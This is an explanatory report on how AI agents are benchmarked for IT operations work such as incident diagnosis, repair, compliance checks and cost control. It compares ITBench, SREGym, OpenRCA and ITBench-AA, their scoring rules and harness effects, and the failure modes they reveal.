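# Benchmarking AI agents on IT operations: what the measures capture and what they miss

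## IT operations work and how a benchmark is built from it

IT operations is the work of keeping computer systems running after they are built. Operations staff watch for problems, repair outages, enforce security rules, add and remove capacity, and control costs. The core of the job is keeping services available and fast and responding when they fail, which many software companies call site reliability engineering (SRE). Large systems fail routinely. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a test suite from IBM, cites a figure of about a thousand machine failures and thousands of disk failures in a year for a new cluster of machines at Google. It adds that software bugs and configuration mistakes now cause far more outages than hardware does.

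Companies have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. Azure, AWS and Google Cloud all offer agents for operating and troubleshooting cloud systems (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*). Much of the public evidence on how well such agents work comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. How well a benchmark score predicts reliability in production depends on how much of the job the test reproduces.

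### One incident, from alert to recovery

An incident is an event in which a service fails or degrades and someone must respond. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) provides a public example. Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures AI models, developed this benchmark from IBM's data. The broken system is a demonstration web shop from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software. The shop has no real customers, so a background program imitates them to ensure there is always traffic, as OpenTelemetry's *Telemetry Features* explains.

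The shop consists of many small programs called services. One of them, the frontend, serves the web pages and calls the others. They all run on Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs and restarts software containers on a group of machines. Kubernetes groups containers into units called pods, and engineers describe the setup they want in text files called manifests.

A running system also records data about itself, known as telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* lists three forms:

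- Metrics are numbers measured over time, such as the share of requests that fail.
- Logs are the lines of text that programs write as they work.
- Traces follow single requests from one service to the next.

An incident usually begins with an alert, which a rule triggers when a metric crosses a set limit. In a real incident that Jha and colleagues describe, the rule fired when more than 1% of a service's requests had failed over the last ten minutes. Seven such alerts arrived, all from one underlying problem. Somebody therefore has to triage the alerts by deciding which belong together, how urgent they are and who or what should handle them. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's SRE handbook, advises engineers in a major outage to get the system working as well as they can before they look for the cause. They can, for instance, send traffic to a healthy cluster, and they should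 save the logs for later analysis.

The next step is diagnosis, which means naming the root cause: the defect that set off the incident and the component that contains it. In the web shop, users' requests are failing somewhere on the path through the frontend. The agent reads the alerts to find when the trouble started. It uses traces and logs from that period to narrow the failure to frontend traffic, and the topology, a map of which services depend on which, to identify the affected services. It then reads the manifests and finds a network policy named frontend-block-all-ports. A network policy is a Kubernetes rule about which connections a pod may have.

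Network policies make this kind of mistake easy. A pod accepts connections from anywhere unless a policy selects it, in which case it accepts only the connections that some policy allows, as Red Hat's *Network policies* explains. A single short policy that permits nothing can therefore cut off a program whose own code is fine.

The last step is repair, an action that restores the service (many papers call it mitigation). Here an engineer would delete the policy with a single command, then watch the error rate fall and the alert clear. ITBench-AA omits repair. Its agents work on a snapshot, a recording of the broken system's state and telemetry that they can query but not change, and the task ends when the agent names the policy. Diagnosis alone is still hard. As of November 2026, the leading model on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 56.2%.

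Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the underlying defect, in this case the policy. It can cause errors, which are abnormal behaviour inside the system, such as connections that never reach the frontend. An error becomes a failure when it spreads far enough for users to notice, for example when a page does not load. Some errors never become failures because the system recovers before anyone is affected. The agent starts from failures and errors and has to reason back to the fault.

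Alerts can be far removed from their cause. The seven alerts in the incident from Jha and colleagues began when staff at a commercial data platform accidentally removed healthy machines while shrinking a search database to save on cloud costs. The main copy of some data failed while its replica was still starting up. The database could no longer assign that data to a machine, and its status turned red. Other services could not read from it, and error rates rose on seven of them. The team took 60 minutes to detect the incident, 60 more to diagnose it and another 120 to repair it, partly by trial and error, because nobody could undo the deletions.

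### The four parts of a benchmark problem

To turn incidents like these into a test, researchers need to break a system on purpose, in the same way each time, and know the right answer in advance. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 90 such problems, defines each problem as P = (E, I, F, O).

E is the system environment: the application, its databases and the Kubernetes software that manages both. I is the agent interface, the tools the agent can use to observe the system and act on it. F is the set of faults the researchers introduce, a practice called fault injection. F can also include noise, harmless disturbance unrelated to the fault, such as a pod that crashes and recovers by itself. O is the scoring check, the rule or program that determines whether the agent succeeded (many papers call it an oracle or verifier). SREGym has two checks per problem, one for the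 diagnosis and one for the repair.

In one SREGym problem, the user service of a demonstration social network has the wrong network port. The problem is a short program that starts the application, changes the port, and stores a sentence stating the true root cause. The agent first submits a written diagnosis, which a second language model, the model judge, compares with the stored sentence. The agent then signals that it has finished its repair, and a program inspects the running system.

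| Part | Wrong port, SREGym | Blocked frontend, ITBench-AA |
|---|---|---|
| Environment (E) | A running copy of the application, which the agent can change (a live testbed) | A snapshot of the web shop |
| Interface (I) | Queries for metrics, logs and traces; Kubernetes commands; a submit command | A command line for reading the recorded files |
| Faults (F) | A wrong port, with or without noise | A network policy that blocks the frontend |
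| Scoring check (O) | A model judge for the diagnosis; a program that inspects the system for the repair | A comparison of the components the agent named with IBM's list of root causes |

Each part of a benchmark limits what the score can mean. The faults are only those that someone thought of and managed to reproduce. A snapshot makes comparison fair by giving every agent the same evidence, but it cannot test a repair. Clark and colleagues object that it also removes the skill of probing a system and watching how it responds. The scoring check matters at least as much. In ITBench, the goal of an SRE task is to clear the alert, while SREGym's repair check tests whether the fault is resolved and the system is healthy. Restarting a service can sometimes clear the alert without fixing the defect.

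Models do not behave identically from run to run, so testers usually repeat each task. The most common summary is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in sᵢ of nᵢ attempts at task i, and there are N tasks, then

pass@1 = (1/N) × (s₁/n₁ + s₂/n₂ + … + s_N/n_N).

Jha and colleagues' agent, running on the 2024 model GPT-4o, diagnosed one incident in 6 of 10 runs, another in 1 of 10 and a third in 8 of 10. Its average success rate over those three incidents, or pass@1, is (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.8)/3, or 50%. An agent that always solved half its tasks and never solved the rest would also score 50%, but an operator could plan around it far more easily. Measuring consistency requires a different metric, pass^k, which is the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed.

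### The model and its harness

Every benchmark of agents tests a model together with its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions, memory and limits. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

The harness has a large effect on an agent's score, though most measurements of this effect come from tests outside IT operations. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark *SWE-bench Pro* in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long workflows across languages, Claude Opus 4.8 had a pass@1 of 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in OpenAI's Codex. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight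 model, reached 0.793 in Claude Code, so comparing that score with Opus's score in Codex would make Qwen look like the better model.

There is no single best harness that everybody could adopt. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that the leading harness depended on the model, and that the MiniMax model's scores in two harnesses differed by 18 percentage points. *How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, found that picking the best harness improved results about as much as picking the best model. Clark and colleagues also found differences between harnesses in operations tests. With no noise, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 61.5% correct diagnoses in Stratus, a harness designed for SRE, and 72.6% in Claude Code, though it did slightly better on repairs in Stratus.

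Artificial Analysis and IBM deal with this by running every model in the same harness, Stirrup. This allows a fair comparison of models within Stirrup, but rankings can change with the harness, so they may not hold for a company that uses a different one.

### How operations differs from writing code

Agents have their longest record of benchmark results in coding, where testers can run the software to check it. On SWE-bench Verified, a solution passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. An agent with a test suite can try an idea, see it fail and try again, and the failed attempt usually does little harm beyond the lost time. Operations work offers much less opportunity for this kind of safe trial and error.

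An agent generally sees only part of the system's state. Jha and colleagues describe its position with three equations. At step t the system is in a state sₜ, and the agent sees an observation oₜ = h(sₜ). It picks an action aₜ = f(oₜ | earlier observations and actions), and the system moves to a new state, sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ). The observation can leave out a great deal. Jha and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of applications have tracing switched on, so in most real incidents the traces that helped to find the blocked frontend would not exist.

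The third equation also describes an easier setting than production, because its state changes only in response to what the agent does. A production system changes while the agent is examining it, because customers arrive, Kubernetes restarts pods, and other people and agents are at work. Li and colleagues give an example with two agents and one virtual machine. Agent A wants to delete the machine permanently, and agent B wants to delete it and create a fresh one. B deletes it first, so A's command fails. B then creates the replacement, and A, which is still retrying, deletes it. Each agent did what its instructions required, and the error message A received contained nothing about B's plan.

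Actions can also do harm. Jha and colleagues list deleting a whole machine from a Kubernetes cluster among the risks of letting a model run commands, and they confine their test agents to containers for that reason. The database incident above began with an operator's own maintenance work. Even deleting the policy in the web shop could do harm, since engineers use network policies to isolate components deliberately. A careful engineer would want to know who created this one, and why, before removing it.

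Finally, an agent's success can be judged only by how the system behaves after the repair. Some overloads, known as metastable failures, continue after the original surge has passed because requests time out and clients keep resending them. Clark and colleagues include such failures, so their scoring check has to monitor the system over time to distinguish a recovery from a relapse. A single check a minute after the repair could pass an agent whose fix was about to fail.

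### Kinds of evidence

No single test design covers all of this. The available studies fall into six groups, which answer different questions:

- Recorded incidents: can an agent find the root cause when the evidence is fixed and nothing it does can change the system?
- Live testbeds with injected faults: can it also repair the system, and does the repair last without damage elsewhere?
- Long continuous runs: can it keep handling alerts and faults as they arrive, over hours or days?
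- Audits of the benchmarks: are the scores correct, and can one compare them?
- Calculation: what failure rate would a given score imply over many incidents?
- Reports from production: what happened when companies let agents work on systems that people depend on?

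## ITBench: incidents, compliance and cost control in one suite

IBM and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released ITBench in February 2025, when tests of operations agents were small and mostly covered a single job. Jha and colleagues counted ten incident problems in AIOpsLab, the closest comparable benchmark, while ITBench had 94 scenarios across three jobs. Of these, 42 are incidents for site reliability engineers and 50 are compliance checks, in which staff under the chief information security officer (CISO) establish whether systems follow security rules. The other two concern financial operations (FinOps), the practice of controlling a company's cloud spending.

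The agents in this first round ran on models from 2024, so their scores are a historical baseline. Newer models score much higher on Artificial Analysis' ITBench-AA, though it uses different scoring rules.

### How a scenario is specified

Jha and colleagues write a scenario as p = ⟨M, E, T, D⟩:

- M is the metadata: a name, a description, the job role, the class of problem, a difficulty rating and the correct answer. For an incident, the correct answer lists the faulty component, the chain of components through which the trouble spread, and plausible repairs.
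- E is the environment, a live testbed. For incidents this is usually a Kubernetes cluster that runs a demonstration application and the tools that monitor it.
- T is the set of triggering events, such as the alert "High Error Rate on adservice".
- D is the desired outcome. For an incident, it is that the events in T have cleared from E.

SREGym's definition has no separate place for the alert. In ITBench the alert both opens the task and decides whether a repair counts.

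A control program installs the environment, injects the fault and confirms that the application is running and the expected alerts have fired. It then gives the agent access. The agent works until it reports that it has finished or runs out of time. The control program then scores the result and removes the environment. The team published 11 of the 94 scenarios as examples and withheld the rest for scoring, so that developers could not tune their agents to them.

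### Where the scenarios come from

The ITBench team looked for recurring patterns in 105 real incidents from IBM's own online products. It used several of these patterns and left out others that were too complicated to reproduce accurately, so the selection probably leans towards incidents that are easy to reproduce.

A staged incident can differ greatly from the original. Jha and colleagues describe three ways to recreate the search-database outage discussed earlier, which began when staff removed healthy machines. The first changes the database's port or address so that other services cannot reach it, the second deletes a machine and its storage, much as the staff did, and the third makes part of the data read-only. Changing the address produces the same alerts as the original outage, but an engineer can fix it by restoring one value, whereas nobody could undo the real deletions.

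The 42 incident scenarios contain only 21 distinct faults, such as a memory leak, a corrupt software image or a delayed network connection. Each fault appears once with request traces and once without.

The compliance tasks are based on the "CIS benchmarks", which are lists of security settings recommended by the Center for Internet Security (CIS). One rule requires that only authorised users can schedule jobs on a Linux machine. Companies apply these same rules, so only the violations are artificial, and the compliance scenarios involve less simulation than the incidents do.

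The team found no standard test for cost control. It took its categories from the FinOps Foundation, an industry body, and produced two scenarios. In one, the limit that triggers a cost alert is too low. The other involves an autoscaler, a program that adds and removes copies of a service as demand changes. It is badly configured and creates more copies than the service needs.

### How difficulty is rated

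The difficulty of an incident is the geometric mean of three counts:

complexity = ∛(length of the fault's chain × number of repair steps × number of technologies)

One memory leak passes through 8 links, takes 6 steps to repair and involves 3 technologies, so it scores ∛(8 × 6 × 3), or about 5.2. A failed pod with 1 link, 1 step and 2 technologies scores ∛2, or about 1.3. On this measure, 10 of the 42 scenarios are easy, 22 are medium and 10 are hard.

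Jha and colleagues chose these counts because they describe the incident itself. They left out the skills an engineer would need and the number of queries a diagnosis takes, since both depend on the team and its tools. The formula can therefore underrate the difficulty of an incident with a short chain whose evidence is hard to find. Compliance scenarios are rated by type of task, and of the two cost scenarios, one is rated easy and the other hard.

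### What counts as success

An SRE agent passes diagnosis if the component it names as the root cause exactly matches the recorded one, and passes repair if the alert clears. The diagnosis score did not cover what was wrong with the component, because the team had no automatic way to grade a written explanation. So an agent could name the right component for the wrong reason and still pass diagnosis.

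In a compliance task, the agent receives a rule in English and has to write code that checks it. One rule allows at most a minute to complete a remote login to a Linux machine. The agent writes one program to collect the machine's settings and another, in Rego, to judge them. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used policy engine. In other tasks, the agent writes or updates a policy for Kyverno, a policy engine for Kubernetes. ITBench runs the code on a system with planted violations and compares the resulting "pass" or "fail" verdict with the known answer. The agent does not have to correct the violation.

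A cost task begins with an alert, for example that an application costs 20% more than expected. The right response depends on the cause. If demand has really grown and the budget allows it, the agent should raise the alert's limit. If the autoscaler is adding copies while the existing ones sit nearly idle, the agent should correct its settings. Naming the right cause passes diagnosis. For the repair, ITBench also measures how near the agent brings costs and efficiency to the best achievable values:

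proximity = 1 − |observed − optimal| / optimal

If the optimal processor cost is $10 an hour and the agent leaves it at $15, the proximity is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 at $5 an hour, where the application would probably have too little capacity. The formula penalises overspending and underspending equally, though an operator might mind an overloaded application far more than a high bill.

### Partial credit for a near miss

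Exact matching gives zero both to an agent that names the component next to the fault and to one that guesses wildly. Jha and colleagues therefore added a partial score, the Normalized Topology-Aware Match (NTAM), which uses the map of how the system's components connect. It works in five steps:

1. Represent the system as a graph. Each component is a node, and each relationship between two components is an edge. One such relationship is that a Kubernetes deployment, the object that keeps a service's pods running, owns the group of pods it manages.
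2. Measure the distance between each component the agent named and the correct one. A shorter distance earns more credit, and the type of edge also matters. Components with few others beneath them earn more than components with many, because naming them narrows the search further.
3. Weight the credit by position in the fault's chain, so that finding the root cause is worth more than finding a service that merely suffered from it.
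4. Deduct credit if the agent named too many or too few components.
5. Scale the result to lie between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

The team calculates NTAM twice, once for the root cause alone and once for the whole chain. Suppose the true root cause is a single pod of the web shop's email service, and five agents give different answers:

| Agent's answer | Exact match | Effect under NTAM |
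|---|---|---|
| The email pod | 1 | Full credit |
| The deployment that manages the pod | 0 | Substantial credit, since it is close and has few components beneath it |
| The namespace, a named group of resources that holds the whole shop | 0 | Less credit, since almost everything lies beneath it |
| The frontend, several connections away | 0 | Little credit |
| The email pod and four healthy services | 0 | Credit for the pod, less a deduction for the extra names |

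The paper describes these steps in words, without giving a formula or the weights, so an example can show only roughly how NTAM would rank the answers. The weights are adjustable, so two testers who chose different ones would get different scores for the same answers.

GPT-4o averaged a score of 0.39 for identifying the root cause and named it exactly in 13.8% of runs. Exact answers score 1, so its other runs must have averaged about 0.29. Some of its wrong answers were evidently close to the fault, which could save an engineer some searching, but an automated repair aimed at a neighbouring component would miss the fault.

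### The first results

The baseline SRE harness has two agents. The diagnosis agent reads the alerts, gathers telemetry and writes a report, which the repair agent uses to plan and carry out a fix. Both make their requests in English, and a language model translates each request into a query or a Kubernetes command. Jha and colleagues ran this harness with four models, ten times per scenario, for a total of 420 runs per model.

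GPT-4o did best. It diagnosed 13.8% of runs and repaired 11.4%. Llama 3.3 70B diagnosed 3.1% and repaired 3.3%, while Granite 3.1 8B diagnosed 3.6% and repaired 0.2%. Llama 3.1 8B managed 1.0% and 2.0%. GPT-4o's results varied widely with the conditions:

| GPT-4o on incidents | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Easy | 36.0% | 21.0% |
| Medium | 7.7% | 12.3% |
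| Hard | 5.0% | 0% |
| With traces | 18.1% | 20.0% |
| Without traces | 9.5% | 2.9% |

ITBench cites the drop in success from easy to hard incidents as support for its difficulty formula. The pattern is clear for repair, since no model fixed a hard incident in any run. For diagnosis, models did clearly better on easy incidents, but the gap between medium and hard is smaller than its statistical error.

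GPT-4o repaired medium incidents more often than it diagnosed them, because a fix can work even if the agent doesn't understand the fault. In one scenario, a fault was corrupting requests to the email service. An agent using Llama 3.3 70B blamed a memory limit and started a second copy of the service, and the alert cleared. Jha and colleagues have also seen human engineers clear incidents without finding the cause. By contrast, GPT-4o diagnosed one easy scenario in most of its runs with traces, but no agent ever repaired it.

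Removing the traces reduced repair more than diagnosis. GPT-4o's repair rate fell from 20.0% to 2.9%, while its diagnosis rate roughly halved. (The paper's main text understates the fall in diagnosis because it gives the overall 13.8% as the score with traces, instead of the correct 18.1% in the appendix.) GPT-4o's NTAM score for the root cause fell less steeply, from 0.45 to 0.32. Without traces, it seems to have found the right area fairly often but not the component at fault. The two smallest models did no worse without traces, but they diagnosed very little even with them.

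ITBench gives the agent traces in half its incident scenarios, but only an estimated 20% of real applications have them, so the overall score doesn't apply directly to production. Weighting GPT-4o's results by that estimate lowers its diagnosis rate from 13.8% to 11.2% and its repair rate from 11.4% to 6.3%.

The small number of distinct faults also limits the results. The paper reports a standard error of 1.7 percentage points for GPT-4o's diagnosis score, which is what 420 independent runs would give. But the runs are repeated attempts at 21 faults, so how well the agent would diagnose a fault outside the set is much less certain than the standard error implies.

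The reported times are also of little use for judging how useful an agent is. GPT-4o took an average of 72 seconds to reach a diagnosis, counting only the runs in which it was right. Llama 3.1 8B was faster, at 58 seconds, but was right only about 1% of the time.

For compliance, the team tested eight models with eight runs per scenario. The two GPT models led:

| Compliance task | Rating | Scenarios | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
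|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a new Kyverno policy | Easy | 10 | 40.3% | 16.2% |
| Write an OPA check for Kubernetes | Medium | 10 | 39.3% | 43.1% |
| Write an OPA check for Linux | Medium | 20 | 7.6% | 30.4% |
| Update an existing Kyverno policy | Hard | 10 | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| All tasks | | 50 | 24.7% | 25.2% |

In Jha and colleagues' table, GPT-4o did better on the hard tasks than on the medium Linux ones, and GPT-4o-mini did worst on the easiest and hardest tasks. These results contradict the paper's claim that all models struggle more as difficulty rises. The two models have nearly the same average score but quite different strengths, so a company that only checks Linux machines would learn little from the average.

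Some failures had little to do with security. In one run with Llama 3.1 405B, the agent collected the login settings correctly but could not write valid Rego. It kept revising the syntax until it reached the retry limit, and its final program would not run.

On the two cost scenarios, GPT-4o found the cause in 33% of runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 17%. The two 8B models never found it, and no model successfully repaired the problem. In one run, the agent saw that an advertising service had many copies and recommended removing some without checking how busy they were. The application was under heavy load, so following the advice would have cut costs but harmed customers.

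The proximity scores hardly distinguish the models. All four models score between 0.47 and 0.49 on processor cost, including the two that never found a cause. The scores may mostly reflect how far each scenario starts from the optimum. Two scenarios are also too few to show much about cost control in general.

### Why the headline figures changed

In July 2025 the team presented a second version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The abstract of Jha and colleagues gives 102 scenarios and new headline scores:

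| Job | First version, 94 scenarios | ICML version, 102 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| SRE | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Compliance | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| FinOps | 0% | 25.8%, excluding anomaly detection |

Read on their own, these figures suggest that agents got slightly worse at incidents and much better at cost control. Neither conclusion follows.

The SRE figure almost certainly changed because the criterion switched from diagnosis to repair. In the first version's results, GPT-4o has a diagnosis rate of 13.8% and a repair rate of 11.4%. Jha and colleagues label the 11.4% "Failure Mitigation" in their conference slides, which still list 42 SRE scenarios. Both abstracts say agents "resolve" the stated share of SRE scenarios, but that word is accurate only for the repair rate.

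The first version's headline also mixed criteria, comparing a diagnosis rate for incidents with a repair rate of 0% for costs. Using the same criterion for both would have been fairer. The repair rates were 11.4% for incidents and 0% for costs, while the diagnosis rates were 13.8% for incidents and 33% for costs, so the criterion determines which job has the higher rate.

The rise in the FinOps score reflects a different set of tasks. The slides list 42 SRE and 50 compliance scenarios, which leaves 10 of the 102 for FinOps, up from 2. They describe the 25.8% as covering "Cost Analysis & Optimization". The abstract reports anomaly detection, the task of spotting unusual data points, separately, with an F1 score of 0.35. F1 combines precision, the share of an agent's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real anomalies that it finds:

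F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent with 35% precision and 35% recall would get this F1 score. The score cannot be averaged with the 25.8%, which is a success rate.

The compliance figure of 25.2% matches the first version's score for GPT-4o-mini. The slides give 24.7%, which matches GPT-4o.

### How the runs fail

None of these percentages tells a developer what to fix. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), a group from UC Berkeley and IBM, tried to supply that information with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. MAST lists 14 ways in which agents fail, which its developers drew from more than 1,600 records of agent runs. It sorts them into three categories:

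- System design: the agent repeats steps, loses the conversation history or does not know when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents, or between an agent and its surroundings: it fails to ask for clarification, wanders off the task or acts against its own reasoning.
- Verification: it ends the task too early or checks its answer badly.

The group applied the taxonomy to 310 records of an SRE agent working on ITBench incidents. They call these records traces, but they are logs of the agent's own steps and have nothing to do with the request traces in telemetry. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, reported the counts for three models:

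| Model | Runs | Mean recall | Kinds of failure per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Recall here is the share of true causes that appear among the agent's answers. An agent may give up to three to five answers, and wrong ones do not lower its recall. Gemini's 75.5% recall is therefore not comparable with GPT-4o's 13.8%, which counts only exact matches.

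The three models failed in different ways. Gemini usually followed its plan but then accepted a conclusion without checking it properly. Poor checking was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Kimi-K2 often stopped too early or did not recognise that it had finished. In 92% of its failed runs it also took steps that did not match its reasoning, and in about a quarter it stopped investigating the incident, typically to debug its own investigation scripts after a minor error. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the conversation in 24% of runs and could forget the alerts it was investigating. Kimi-K2 lost track in 7% of runs and Gemini in none.

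The comparison with successful runs also showed that some behaviour that looks bad does little harm. More than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps. Repetition is often sensible in operations, because an engineer may query the same metric several times to see whether a service is stabilising. A developer who looked only at failed runs might have tried to remove this repetition.

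Because of these differences, Sebin and colleagues recommend different remedies. For Gemini, they recommend that the harness refuse to end a run without outside evidence, such as a cleared alert. For Kimi-K2, they suggest that ordinary code, not the model, decide when to stop. In earlier MAST experiments, better prompts improved performance by at most about 15.6%, while changes to the system's structure improved it by up to 53%. The article does not report a new ITBench run with any of these changes, so their value for incident work is untested. A harness that waits for the alert to clear would also have accepted the mistaken diagnosis of the email service.

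The analysis shows which behaviours accompany failure, but it gives weaker evidence about which ones cause it. Some of the link is true by definition, since an agent that submits a wrong answer has almost always checked it badly or stopped too soon. The article also classifies failures inconsistently. It treats poor checking and mismatches between reasoning and action as fatal, with poor checking the leading fatal flaw, but also lists both among the failures from which agents recover. The counts are most useful for choosing which change to try first with a particular model, and that change would then need to be tested in new runs.

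## Tests on recorded incidents: finding the root cause

Jha and colleagues installed a live system, broke it and removed it for every ITBench run. Many researchers avoid that work by recording a failure once and giving every agent the same recording, but this limits the test to diagnosis.

### Knowledge questions

The simplest tests contain no incident. Rootly, which is building its own SRE agent, tests models in *SRE-skills-bench* with fixed questions about infrastructure code, cloud configurations and which code change belongs to which request. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.8% in February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.3%.

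Scores this high barely distinguish the best models, and these models score much lower on incidents. On ITBench-AA, where the agent has to investigate a broken system, GPT-5.5 scored 46% and the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30%. That is a gap of 16 points, compared with half a point on the questions.

Rootly's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, a comparison of Anthropic's models, reports a similar mismatch. Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.4% on the questions and the more expensive Opus 4.6 scored 94.7%, but the two found the root cause about equally often on a private set of real production incidents. Rootly published no figures for that set. The questions are more useful for finding gaps in a model's knowledge. Sonnet scored 75.7% on security settings for S3, Amazon's file storage service, and Opus scored 91.9%, a difference that would matter to a company that wanted an agent to review access permissions.

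### OpenRCA: searching recorded telemetry

Microsoft's *OpenRCA*, released in January 2025, gives the agent recorded telemetry to search. It contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with 68 GB of logs, metrics and traces. At release, the best agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 11.34% of the cases.

These tests are difficult partly because of the amount of data. Gopal and Krishnan (2026) explain in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* that the agent receives about 2 GB of telemetry from a half-hour window containing the failure. No current model can read that much at once, so the agent writes code to search the files. Depending on the question, it must name the faulty component, the reason for the fault, the time it began (to within 60 seconds), or some combination of these. A case counts as solved only if every requested item is right.

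Scores have since risen. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. Gopal and Krishnan cite RCAFlow, a system running on the model DeepSeek-V3, which solved between 34% and 47% of cases, depending on the dataset. But RCAFlow relied on a knowledge base of rules about how faults show up in these particular systems. Without it, RCAFlow solved only 10% to 16%.

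Gopal and Krishnan tested how much such rules help. One of OpenRCA's datasets covers two deployments of the same application. The researchers compared an agent's results on one deployment with the known answers and extracted rules for telling the faults apart. With those rules, the agent solved 35.9% of cases on the other deployment, up from 14.1%. When the same model wrote rules using only the names of the faults and metrics, the score rose to just 19.2%.

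Knowledge of how faults appear in this application's telemetry therefore accounted for most of the difference. An agent with good notes on a company's past incidents might do much better in production than a benchmark without such notes suggests. It could do much worse than its benchmark score suggests if the company moved it to a system that nobody had documented.

### OpenRCA 2.0: right answers without a reason

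OpenRCA grades only the final answer, so an agent can earn credit by picking the component with the most suspicious log line. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) calls this "keyword luck". Coding tests have the same problem. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study in which, depending on the model, 0.5% to 23.2% of the coding runs that passed their tests had reached the correct patch by a chaotic or unverified route.

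*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording how each fault spread as well as where it began. Researchers injected the faults, so they know where each one started. They label its spread by working forward from there and verifying each step from cause to effect, which is more reliable than reasoning back from the symptoms. In one case from a related dataset, *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1*, an overloaded processor slows the search service of a hotel booking site and sets off alarms at both search and the frontend. The recording includes telemetry from before and after the injection, so an agent can compare the broken system with the healthy one.

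Fang and colleagues tested 11 models on 500 cases and scored the answers in several ways:

| What the agent had to do | Average success |
|---|---|
| Name exactly the right set of root causes | 20.7% |
| Name at least one correct service | 76.0% |
| Name a correct service and link it to the symptom by a verified path | 61.5% |

The same agents score between 21% and 76%, depending on the criterion. One correct service might be enough for an engineer who wants a place to start looking, but an automated repair needs the exact set. In about a fifth of the cases where agents found a correct service, they did not correctly explain how the fault there had caused the symptom (last row).

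### ITBench-AA: all the causes and nothing else

ITBench-AA also requires the complete set of causes. It has 59 incident tasks, 40 public and 19 private. The model searches each snapshot and submits a list of the components it identifies as causes of the incident. Every model runs in the same harness, has at most 100 turns per task and attempts each task three times.

Artificial Analysis and IBM call their scoring rule "average precision at full recall". If the agent misses any true cause, it scores 0 for that attempt. If it finds them all, then

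score = number of true causes / number of components on the agent's list.

Suppose that A and B are faulty components and that C and D are healthy ones:

| True causes | Agent's list | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 |
| A | A, C, D | 1/3 |
| A and B | A | 0 |
| A and B | A, B, C | 2/3 |

The rule stops an agent from scoring well by listing every possible cause. It also gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, unlike the partial score in the original ITBench.

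The headline score is the average of all 177 attempts, so an agent can score 50% without solving half the incidents. One agent might always name the true cause and one healthy component, which scores 1/2 every time. Another might name only the true cause in half its attempts and miss it in the rest. An engineer could quickly check the two components the first agent names, but would learn nothing from half of the second agent's reports.

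The results at the launch in May 2026 were:

| Model | Score | Average turns | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | | $5.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 31 | |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 42% | | |
| GLM-5.1 | 40% | | $1.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40% | | $1.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38% | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37% | 58 | $0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30% | 83 | $2.23 |

(Artificial Analysis and IBM's launch article gives turns and costs for only some of the models.)

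Longer investigations did not produce better scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took the most turns in the table and scored lowest. Artificial Analysis and IBM explain that models that investigate too much tend to list extra components. Some of these were only affected by the incident, and listing them would waste an engineer's time in production too. Others belong to the test itself, such as the controller of Chaos Mesh, the tool that injects some of the faults. An agent that names the controller has found the fault's actual origin but loses points for it. Few real outages involve such a controller, so this part of the penalty has little bearing on performance in production.

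Price did not predict scores well either. Opus 4.7 cost 38 times as much per task as Gemma, a small open-weight model, and scored 10 points higher. Even $5.38 per task is little compared with the cost of a serious outage, but a company that ran an agent on every minor alert might prefer the cheaper model.

The top score has since risen by about nine points to 56.2%, held by GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis now lists Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra takes the fewest turns, averaging 12.9, but is not among the three highest scorers.

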